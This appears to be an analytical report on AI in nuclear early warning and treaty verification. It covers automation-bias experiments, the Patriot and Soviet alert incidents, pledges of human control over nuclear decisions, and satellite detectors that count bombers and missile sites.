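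The Canadian Pugwash Group, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, wants governments to adopt this policy of not retaliating before a nuclear detonation. It says the policy would eliminate the risk of starting a nuclear war because of a false warning. That is very nearly true, because no cities would be destroyed after a false warning of a missile attack. But a system that reports explosions could also be wrong, and a single real explosion could be an accident.

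Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the option to launch early. They argue that an enemy who expects the US might use it cannot count on destroying the silo missiles on the ground, and is therefore less likely to attack. They also worry about an attack that kills the president or cuts communications with the submarines. But they write that several American administrations have had a policy of not relying on early launch, and that a massive Russian strike on US nuclear forces is extremely unlikely. Their recommendations include making the forces and communications more likely to survive, so that a president would feel less pressure to hurry. This could extend the deadline for a decision by hours, which is more time than a faster classifier would add.

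Another proposal is to take missiles off alert, so that nobody could launch them quickly. A common objection is that in a crisis each side would race to make its missiles ready again, and might attack before the other had finished. Podvig proposes taking them off alert secretly. Missiles that are off alert cannot be launched by mistake, whether or not the other side knows, and an attacker who does not know could not count on finding them unready. Chambers and colleagues doubt that the secret would last. Podvig's plan also lets each side put its missiles back on alert, and a side would be most likely to do that in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

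Reducing the number of missiles on alert might not remove the pressure either. Podvig calculated that if each side cut its 2005 forces to 500 alert warheads, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike.

### What the Soviet satellites were for

In 2000, Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote that Soviet radars could give leaders as much as 15 minutes to decide, and that the Soviet Union added satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. This seems to contradict Podvig's 2025 paper on false alarms, in which he writes that the satellites could not increase the time available for a decision.

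They are consistent if the 30 minutes are counted from the first alert and the decision needs confirmation. A satellite could report a launch from Montana almost half an hour before impact, but Soviet radars could not confirm it until much later. Podvig calculated in 2006 that confirmation from both systems would come 15 to 17 minutes before impact in many cases, and as little as ten minutes before in some. To use the earlier quarter of an hour to decide whether to launch, Soviet leaders would have had to trust the satellites alone, and the satellite warning on 26 September 1983 was false.

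The Soviet plan did not require leaders to take that risk. They could respond to an early warning with only the preliminary command, then wait for explosions. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) adds that Soviet officers expected hours or days of tension before a nuclear war, long enough to move missiles and submarines to safer places. The officers also thought enough weapons would survive an attack. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

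From the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to retaliate while an attack was still in progress, and early warning became more important. This gives only weak support to the fear that governments use better warning to act sooner. Under the new plan, the Soviet Union would still normally have waited for explosions before retaliating, and much of the effort went into strengthening silos so that missiles could be launched after nearby hits.

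### Russia's doctrine since 2020

Russia now openly mentions launch on warning. One of the conditions that could lead to nuclear use under its 2020 nuclear doctrine is "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In November 2024 Russia added another condition, reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". According to SIPRI, this covers drones as well as aircraft and missiles.

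Podvig thinks these passages leave the option open but don't prove that Russia plans to use it. The statements may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and Russia still has the geography that made the Soviet Union choose to wait. He has no doubt that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. In 2003 he was reassured partly because he saw almost no chance that Russia's decaying warning system would recover enough to support launch on warning. That reason is weaker now that Russia has built a new generation of radars and launched the Tundra satellites.

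Accurate AI would not solve one problem with the 2024 wording of Russia's nuclear doctrine, which does not explicitly require the incoming weapons to be nuclear. Ukraine has already attacked Russian bomber bases and an early warning radar with drones. A classifier that correctly reported hundreds of drones taking off could therefore provide the "reliable data" the doctrine mentions, even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon. Russian leaders would still have to decide whether the attack threatened the state, and the text leaves them a lot of discretion.

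### Launch notices and shared data

Advance notice of missile tests can prevent some false alarms. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. If this agreement had been in force in March 1980, American officers would have expected the Soviet submarine missiles whose early tracks seemed to reach Alaska and Oregon. Such notice would not have prevented false alarms caused by reflected sunlight or a faulty chip.

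It also did not cover the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. The notice of that launch probably did not reach its intended recipients, and Norway changed its procedures afterwards. Ordinary software could deliver such notices to warning centres and compare each new track with the announced route. AI might help to read notices in different languages and formats. A match should reduce officers' concern but not cancel the alarm, because an attacker could announce a test and launch something else.

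Sharing the warning data itself would be more ambitious. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to work towards a joint centre, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement to open it in Moscow. Forden and colleagues describe American and Russian officers sitting in one room, each with their own country's display, and looking over each other's shoulders. The two countries tried a version of this over the New Year weekend of 2000, when they feared that computers would mishandle the date. The permanent centre never opened. Some Russians suspected that the United States wanted to learn their system's weaknesses without helping to fix them.

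A cheaper proposal was to send filtered American satellite data to Moscow over a dedicated line, for about $5 million over five years. But Russia might not believe the data, because a government planning a surprise attack would make sure that the shared display stayed empty. An empty display would then be almost equally likely with or without an attack, so it should hardly change a suspicious officer's estimate of the risk of attack. The display would be more useful in calm times, when the officer already expects a malfunction and wants help finding it.

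By 2006 Podvig had come to think that shared data could cause accidents as easily as prevent them. If Russia's system reported an attack and the American data did not, the officers would face the disagreement that the centre was supposed to resolve, possibly in the middle of a crisis. He also argued that improving Russia's own system could make its commanders trust it more than it deserved.

AI could do some of the technical work of a shared centre, such as matching tracks from different sensors, flagging disagreements between the two countries' data, and searching old recordings for a harmless explanation. It could not confirm that the other government had shared everything, and a government could use AI to produce a more convincing false feed. Digital signatures would show that nobody had altered the data after it left the sensor, but not that the sensor had a clear view.

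Forden and colleagues also suggested that the United States and Russia put video cameras at each other's missile fields to show whether silos were opening. Image recognition could watch hundreds of silos at once and alert an officer when a lid moved. However, cameras could not cover submarines, and Podvig warned that in some circumstances officers might take the lack of a warning from a silo sensor as a sign of tampering. A camera that failed during a crisis could therefore cause a false alarm.

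## How operators treat a machine's warning

Extra minutes help only if the officers on duty are willing to doubt an alarm. Soviet officers had good reason to doubt theirs. Podvig writes that operators widely regarded their warning systems as unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions. He lists this among the factors that reduced the danger of nuclear war, and Petrov's distrust of the new satellites is the best-known example. Making warning systems more accurate could weaken this safeguard, because operators have little reason to doubt a false alarm from a system that is nearly always right.

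Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

### A thousand correct reports

Suppose an officer has worked 1,000 nights with an AI warning system, and every night it has correctly reported no attack. On the next night it reports one. The officer may reason that a system with a perfect record is almost certainly right again. The record justifies some trust, because a system that gave false alarms on more than about 0.3% of nights would probably have given one by now. But all 1,000 reports came from nights without an attack, so they show that alarms are rare without showing that an alarm is likely to be real.

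A hypothetical system that never missed an attack and gave one false alarm every 1,000 nights would be right on 99.9% of nights. But if the chance of an attack were one in 1,000 a year, only about one in 366 of its alarms would be real.

An officer on an older system that gave a false alarm every ten nights would have seen about 100 of them in 1,000 nights, and would expect the next alarm to be false too. If that officer believed one false alarm in 1,000, they would believe an average of 0.1 over those 1,000 nights. The new system gives only one false alarm in that time, but the average is the same if its operator has a 10% chance of believing it. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold therefore makes a mistake less likely only if operators become less than a hundred times as likely to believe each one.

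Laboratory research suggests that automation bias would rise among operators if a warning system were consistently accurate, though nobody has measured by how much in a warning centre. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids of constantly high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied.

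Doubting a machine's output can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Psychologists call this mistake, the opposite of trusting a machine too much, algorithm aversion.

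### Experiments with right and wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

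People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. It was about 20% for those who knew least, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their figures count switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error. Those who knew most may have switched less partly because they rejected good advice.

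Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

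Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test three years before the cadets and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was correct in only about half of those, so the 45% seems to include everyone who sensibly kept a correct first answer.

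Warning crews differ from these participants in ways that should help them. Crews train for longer, work in teams, have minutes rather than seconds, and can telephone another command post. People also tend to trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, according to research that Horowitz and Kahn cite. But the participants received wrong advice about half the time, while a warning crew might see years of correct output. The 2016 review suggests this would make automation bias worse. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, which in a warning centre could mean missing an attack.

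Both experiments also measured reactions to scripted advice that was labelled as AI. A current AI model could explain its verdict and answer questions about it, which might make a wrong verdict more persuasive or help an officer find the flaw.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software tracks and classifies incoming objects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries with human crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April the software misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and another battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

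Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths to a chain of human and machine failures. It began with errors in automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and the army's usual practice of relying on the automated settings made the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures, although automation bias is usually described as a weakness of individuals.

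The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its course changed. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They also believed a missile was coming for them, so waiting seemed more dangerous than firing.

A president deciding whether to launch on warning would be in a similar position, relying on a classification made by others, with very little time and missiles that might not survive a delay. The nuclear chain has more safeguards, because several command posts assess a warning and no battery commander can order a launch. The Patriot crews' mistakes are still evidence that a person in the loop gives little protection if that person lacks the time, training or independent information to disagree.

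### The alert order that one command centre obeyed

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command posts of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces: the central command post and those of the missile armies and divisions. One division obeyed. The others recognised that the order was a mistake and ignored it, although standard procedure required them to follow it. Podvig takes the story from a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems.

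The order could not have launched anything, and Podvig does not count it as a true accident. But it is a rare case of many crews facing the same machine error, and nearly all of them overruled it. Software that followed the written procedure would have put every unit on alert.

The outcome is less reassuring where a single mistake can do harm. If each of thirty centres independently had a one in thirty chance of obeying a false order, the chance that at least one would obey would be about 64% (1 − (29/30)³⁰). In a crisis, American intelligence might have noticed one Soviet missile division going on alert and taken it as preparation for war.

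Podvig also gives no details about how the officers recognised the mistake. They may have seen something wrong with the message itself, which would show good judgement, or they may have assumed that such orders were usually faults, in which case they might have ignored a real one too.

### Helping crews to disagree

Showing a crew the raw data beside the machine's conclusion lets them check that conclusion. On 3 June 1980, American officers could dismiss a false alarm quickly, partly because their direct sensor displays were empty. But the experiments suggest that raw data alone is not enough, because some people switched to a wrong answer even in the easier rounds, when they could compare the aircraft with a guide. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently.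 Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

A warning centre could have its crew record their own assessment before the machine's verdict appears. Participants in both experiments answered before seeing the machine's verdict, so people who see it from the start may make more errors than those participants did. Recording an assessment first would cause a short delay, which would matter more in a fifteen-minute attack than in a thirty-minute one.

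Confidence scores can help if they are calibrated, so that nine in ten reports scored at 90% are correct. Engineers can check this for missile tests but not for nuclear attacks. The cadets did respond to information about reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still going on. The comparable civilians hardly reacted. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a meaningless label. A confidence score that is too high could mislead careful officers in the same way.

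A second team, like a second sensor, helps most when it does not share the first one's errors. It should use different sensors or software and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. The evidence for this remedy comes from historical cases such as the Soviet alert order and the comparison of displays in June 1980. Kahn and colleagues recommend future experiments on teams.

Crews could also practise on planted errors, in which the system reports an attack with high confidence and the right response is to reject it. The 2016 review supports this indirectly, since people made fewer automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy varied, and so does the inquiry's criticism of the Patriot crew's training. Such drills would be dangerous on live equipment, because training and test data caused the false alarms of January 1978 and November 1979. A separate simulator avoids that risk,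 but crews would know that the attack could not be real. Instructors would also have to simulate real attacks, or crews would learn to reject every warning.

### What governments have promised

Most public promises about AI and nuclear weapons address a different danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself. The Soviet Union considered something close to this in the 1980s. Podvig describes documents about a reserve command post that could have sent a launch order automatically after it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The idea did not get enough support from Soviet leaders, and the system never operated that way.

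The United States, Britain and France jointly promised human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise on 16 November 2024. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, adds that Russia told a treaty review conference in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. At the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Kimball also notes that the US State Department's 2023 draft declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 promise, but the current version omits it.

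The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits. Those three had already promised human control, so their votes are not evidence that they oppose it.

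The United Nations reported that a broader resolution on military AI passed in the same session by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime" for AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems but does not define "reckless". It comes from a conference rather than from governments. The European Leadership Network reports that more than 200 people took part, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, and says that the 2025 Chicago declaration had more specific proposals on human control.

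The newest and vaguest promise is between Trump and Xi. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

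The wording determines whether a promise reaches the warning as well as the launch:

| Statement | What humans are to control | Does it cover the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, because a warning informs the decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
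| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably, if these include early warning |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | "The final decision to launch" | Not through this promise |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | "major military actions" | Not explicitly |

### A human decision based on a machine's warning

Even the broadest of these promises would allow a launch caused by a software mistake. Suppose AI software mistakes a natural signal for a missile attack. A duty officer looks at the display, finds nothing obviously wrong, and confirms the warning. Nine minutes after the supposed launch, the head of Strategic Command tells the president that confidence in the attack is high. The president cannot inspect the sensor data, has a few minutes at most, and orders a launch. People have assessed the warning, made the decision and carried it out, so the government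 can say that it kept its promise.

Kimball calls a human in the loop necessary but clearly insufficient. He proposes keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch. That would stop software from firing missiles directly, but it would not stop the error in this example, which reaches the president through an officer's briefing. Kimball also quotes a more relevant warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who wrote that using AI to combine data "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive.

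Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission and help it interpret vast data streams. He did not specify in the statement whether those streams include missile warnings.

A promise to address this gap would have to set conditions on the evidence. For example, a government could forbid officers to report high confidence in an attack when a single AI system has interpreted all the data, or require crews to make their own assessment before they see the software's. Other countries could not easily check such rules, but they could ask about them. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing group of experts which AI tools they use and what precautions they take.

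The Rome Declaration also calls on nuclear-armed states to move away from launch on warning, which would make duty officers' trust in the software matter much less.

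## Counting missiles and bombers from satellite images

Analysts checking a treaty have more time than a warning crew, and their main difficulty is the amount of imagery. *Detection via Persistence* (Smartt, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a project led by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that a skilled analyst can search only 100 to 250 square kilometres a day. At that rate, one analyst would need 38,000 to 96,000 working days to search all of China once. Software can do much of the searching. Satellite images have become more important for checking what Russia deploys since New START's inspections were lost.

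### From a satellite pass to a treaty count

To count the bombers at another country's air base, a government's satellite operators first schedule the images. A satellite in low orbit passes over the base at predictable times and can record only part of the ground beneath it, so the operators choose targets in advance. The gap between images has to be shorter than any activity they hope to catch.

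Optical satellites take photographs, which need daylight and a clear sky. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that several companies now sell them at a resolution of 25 cm or better, meaning that each pixel covers a patch of ground roughly 25 cm wide or less. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. A computer combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path into an image as detailed as one from a much larger antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images are harder to interpret because the same aircraft can look quite different from another angle.

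Software then compares the new image with earlier ones. The most sensitive method, coherent change detection, uses the phase of the radar echo, the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. Phase depends on the exact distance to the ground, so the phases from two passes match closely if nothing has disturbed the ground between them. A lorry driving across soft earth disrupts the match along its tracks, even where the tracks are invisible in a photograph. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces one such image, recorded before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, that shows military vehicle tracks near the Russian base at Yelnya.

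Next, an object detector draws a box around each aircraft and labels its type. If the label is doubtful, operators can take another image with a sharper sensor, which they call cueing. Analysts already do this by hand. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes how analysts spotted new structures in free, coarse European satellite images, updated every five days, then examined those places in sharper commercial images.

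Finally, an analyst removes the detector's mistakes and compares the count with the number the other country has declared. A mismatch does not prove a violation, because a missing bomber may be in a hangar, and an aircraft that moved between two bases photographed a day apart could appear at both or at neither. The two governments then need an agreed way to ask for an explanation, such as through the consultative commission that New START set up.

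### How an object detector learns

A detector learns from images that people have labelled. Jordan Wright, one of these people, traced the outline of a Tu-160 bomber on a Russian base, and picked out hundreds of such shapes a day to train an algorithm for a US intelligence agency (The Japan Times, 2022). During training, the detector predicts where the objects are, a formula measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the computer slightly adjusts the detector's internal weights to reduce the error. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then test the finished detector on images they held back from training.

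Training a detector also requires images without missile sites. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, trained a detector on 101 Chinese air defence missile sites. For each site, they added four images of similar countryside without missiles, taken 5 km to the north, south, east and west. They then made 9,504 versions of each image using rotation, small shifts and other changes. This trained the network to recognise a site in any orientation, but added no layouts beyond those in the original 101 sites.

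Two numbers describe how well a detector works:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many misses. In one test from *Change detection for monitoring of man-made objects using time series* (Villamil Lopez, 2023), a detector found all 93 aircraft of one type, a recall of 1. Its precision was 0.959, which implies four false detections (93/97 ≈ 0.959). A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box was more than half of their combined area.

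Raising the detection threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Researchers plot precision against recall across all thresholds and call the area under the curve the average precision. A perfect detector scores 1.

Companies often publish less detail than this about the accuracy of their detectors. Oxford (2025) reports that the radar satellite company ICEYE and the Polish firm SATIM are selling a detector that identifies ships, aircraft and vehicles with "over 90 percent accuracy". A buyer cannot tell from that figure how many aircraft the software missed or how many it reported that were not there.

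### The Dyagilevo demonstration

The most detailed plan for using such software in arms control is a November 2025 proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists. Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, wrote it with Matt Korda, who studies nuclear arsenals at the Federation. It includes a demonstration using radar images that the TerraSAR-X satellite took in 2020 of Dyagilevo, an air base in Russia's Ryazan region. One program showed which objects had moved between satellite passes, and another detected and classified the aeroplanes and helicopters. Morić and Korda conclude that an algorithm can count and classify aircraft, including nuclear bombers.

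The paper's text gives no precision or recall for Dyagilevo, so the demonstration shows that the method can be applied to a real military base, but not how often it makes mistakes there.

The closest published measurements are in the thesis by Villamil Lopez, whom Morić and Korda thank for help with the Dyagilevo images. The thesis used 60 images from the same satellite, showing five unnamed airports and 1,614 labelled aircraft of four types. Its network scores how closely each part of a new image matches stored examples of each aircraft type. In one test, the training images included all five airports, and in the other they excluded the airport used for testing.

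| Aircraft type | Average precision, familiar airports | Average precision, new airport | Aircraft in the new-airport test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 95 |
| 2 | 0.998 | not tested | 0 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.043 | 42 |
| Mean | 0.935 | 0.660 | |

The mean score of 0.660 at the new airport is not very informative, because it includes a perfect score for type 3 that comes from a single aircraft. The network did well on type 1 but failed almost completely on type 4. The type 4 aircraft at the new airport stood at a different angle to the radar, so their echoes looked nothing like the stored examples. Snow lowered the scores much less. A network trained at one airport without winter images scored 0.964 on type 1 in winter, compared with 0.993 when the training and test conditions were similar.

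The host state decides how to park its bombers, so it could park them at angles where the software may miss them. An inspecting state could reduce this risk by collecting examples from many angles before relying on the counts, and by having people check a sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

### Searching a region for missile sites

Counting aircraft at a known base is easier than searching a whole region for something rare. Suppose a detector scans a region divided into one million image tiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the empty ones, producing about 1,000 false leads. If the region contains ten real sites and the detector finds them all, only about 1% of its leads are real. Cannaday and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a detector with 99% accuracy makes 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They warn that analysts who must review so many errors tire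 of them and lose faith in the software.

Their own search covered about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, which contained 16 known air defence missile sites. The software cut the images into 19.7 million overlapping tiles. A detector from an earlier study had produced about 2,100 candidate sites, and the new detector produced 354. Both sets included all 16 real sites, but fewer than one in 20 of the new detector's candidates was real.

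The researchers then trained separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and the vehicles that carry and fire them. A candidate with several of these parts in the right places is more likely to be real. Combining their results removed more than 85% of the errors without losing a known site. Applied to the 338 false candidates, that rate would leave about 50.

People can check lists of that length quickly. In the earlier study, analysts reviewed the 2,100 candidates in an average of about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching the region by eye. The method can be useful even if most of its candidates are wrong, as long as analysts can easily dismiss the errors.

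The 100% recall applies only to sites the researchers already knew about. Two of the 16 were found during the earlier study, so there could be others that both people and software have missed. The detectors for individual parts also had an easier task in the laboratory than in a regional search. The launch vehicle detector found 99.7% of its targets when the comparison images showed nearby ground, but 97.5% when the researchers added similar-looking objects, such as missiles and empty pads.

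### Chinese silos and Iranian car parks

Human analysts made the best-known recent discovery of nuclear forces in satellite images. According to Korda, Hans Kristensen, a colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, noticed a Chinese state television clip of a military exercise and worked out where it had been filmed. The site was a 1,000-square-kilometre missile training area, with new silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes protected the silos from the desert weather and hid them from satellites.

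In the summer of 2021, Korda and other researchers looked for the same domes elsewhere and found three silo fields in northern China with room for 320 missiles. The domes were meant to hide the silos but made them easier to find. Shephard's *China splurges on yet more missile silos* puts about 120 of the silos near Yumen and 110 near Hami, in a field that Korda found in commercial images. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the discoveries.

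A detector could have sped up this search once Kristensen knew what to look for, but it could hardly have started the search, because nobody had labelled examples of the domes to train it on. *Mysterious Rectangle ‘Silos’ Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base* (Trevithick, 2026) describes newer Chinese structures with large, retractable rectangular roofs. A detector trained on round domes might well miss them.

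Finding a structure also does not establish its purpose. In May 2026 Reuters reported that analysts had found more than 80 pads near China's silos. The pads might serve mobile missile launchers or air defence batteries, and software could count them without determining which. Similarly, a count of silos does not show how many contain missiles.

Iran was building a centrifuge assembly hall inside a mountain at its Natanz nuclear site. Satellite images could not show the hall, so researchers at Stanford University studied the traffic outside. An algorithm from the company Orbital Insight counted vehicles in 84 images from May 2018 to May 2021, according to Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory*. The researchers concluded that work had begun between 30 August and 14 September 2020. The number of vehicles at the new site rose ninefold over the next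 three months, then fell in spring 2021. From this drop and other signs, the researchers judged that the excavation was mostly finished, and they expected the hall to be ready in 18 to 24 months.

Counting errors matter less when measuring change over time. If the algorithm missed one vehicle in ten throughout, a ninefold rise would still look like a ninefold rise. Errors matter more in a treaty count, where missing 5% of 700 launchers would leave 35 uncounted. The 84 images were also taken about 13 days apart on average, so the counts could show a trend over months but not what happened on a particular night. The forecast depended on the analysts' knowledge of how such halls are built, which was not built into the software.

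| | Chinese silo fields | Natanz | Chinese air defence sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what searched | Analysts, by eye | Software counted vehicles and analysts interpreted the trend | Software, with people meant to review its candidates |
| What they searched for | Domes over silos | Vehicles near a hidden hall | Missile sites and their parts |
| Result | Room for 320 missiles | Ninefold rise in three months | All 16 known sites, among 354 candidates |
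| Error rate reported | No | No | Yes |

### Exposing weapons to satellites

Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which states would deliberately show their weapons to each other's satellites. Russia and the United States would keep New START's limits, resume their data exchanges, promise not to interfere with satellites, and replace the treaty's inspections with agreed displays.

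The inspecting side would choose a missile silo to check and give the host a time window for opening its door. A resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres is enough to detect an open silo door, and 2.5 to 4.5 metres is enough to observe the vehicles used to load a missile. An appendix to the proposal, based on a 1996 US government brief, gives a stricter figure of 1.5 metres for detecting a vehicle. Commercial satellites already have finer resolution than any of these figures.

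Telling whether a silo is loaded is harder. In a 30 cm commercial image of a submarine with its missile hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or water seals. American spy satellites can resolve about 10 cm, as a photograph of an Iranian launch site that Donald Trump posted in 2019 showed. Morić and Korda think that resolution would be enough in good weather if the host cooperated. The host could paint the tops of its missiles in bright colours, light the insides of its silos, or put radar reflectors in empty silos.

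Satellites might also catch a missile being loaded. A Sandia study from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 takes about 12 hours, with heavy equipment and extra security around the silo. Satellites that photographed the site every six hours would take at least two images during loading. Morić and Korda assume that other missiles take about as long, but the SS-18 is exceptionally heavy, and a smaller missile might need less time. A country could also describe loading as maintenance, in which case analysts would have to notice that it was doing an unusual amount of maintenance.

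Bombers would carry a code on the wings or fuselage, large enough to read from orbit. Radar and a detector would watch the base in all weather, and when the sky cleared they would cue an optical satellite to read the codes. The codes would prevent counting the same aircraft at two bases. They would also help distinguish aircraft whose differences are too small to see in ordinary images. Nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, have a fin on each side about 30 cm long, which is a single pixel in many commercial images.

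Crews could put a code or a simple mark on mobile missile launchers at their base, and remove or cover it before going on patrol. The inspecting side could then count the launchers at the base without the mark helping it track them on patrol. Mobile launchers were also hard to count during on-site inspections. Under New START, the host had an hour to lock down a base after the other side announced which one it would inspect, and American inspectors found that this was often long enough for Russia to move its launchers out.

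To let the other side count a missile's warheads, the host would take the cover off the missile's front end and leave the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, visible while a satellite passed. The inspecting side would name the missile too late for the host to add or remove warheads. A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy, so the count gives only a maximum. But no inspectors would have to travel, so the two sides could agree to many more checks than New START allowed.

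A simpler alternative is a counting rule, which assigns each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. If the rule assigns four to one type, 100 of those missiles count as 400 warheads, whatever they carry. Analysts then need to count only the missiles in satellite images. If a country put six warheads on each missile, the official count would still be 400, so the rule works best when the assigned number is the most the missile can hold.

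The proposal also covers warheads in storage, which New START did not limit. The host would close the storage sites to undeclared traffic and lay metal chains or compacted sand across the access roads. A heavy vehicle would disturb the chains or sand, and coherent change detection would reveal this the next time the radar satellite passed over. The radar images would show that something had crossed, but not what it was carrying.

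### What repeated looks add

Morić and Korda rely less on catching a particular act of cheating than on noticing inconsistencies over time. Repeated looks can make it likely that analysts will notice something, even if each violation is hard to spot. Suppose a country has ten hidden violations, and each has only a 5% chance of being noticed in any one look. Twelve looks give analysts 120 chances to notice a violation. If all the chances are independent, the probability of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or about 99.8%. Analysts would probably not find them all. Any particular violation has a 46% chance of detection (1 − 0.95¹²), so on average they would find four or five of the ten.

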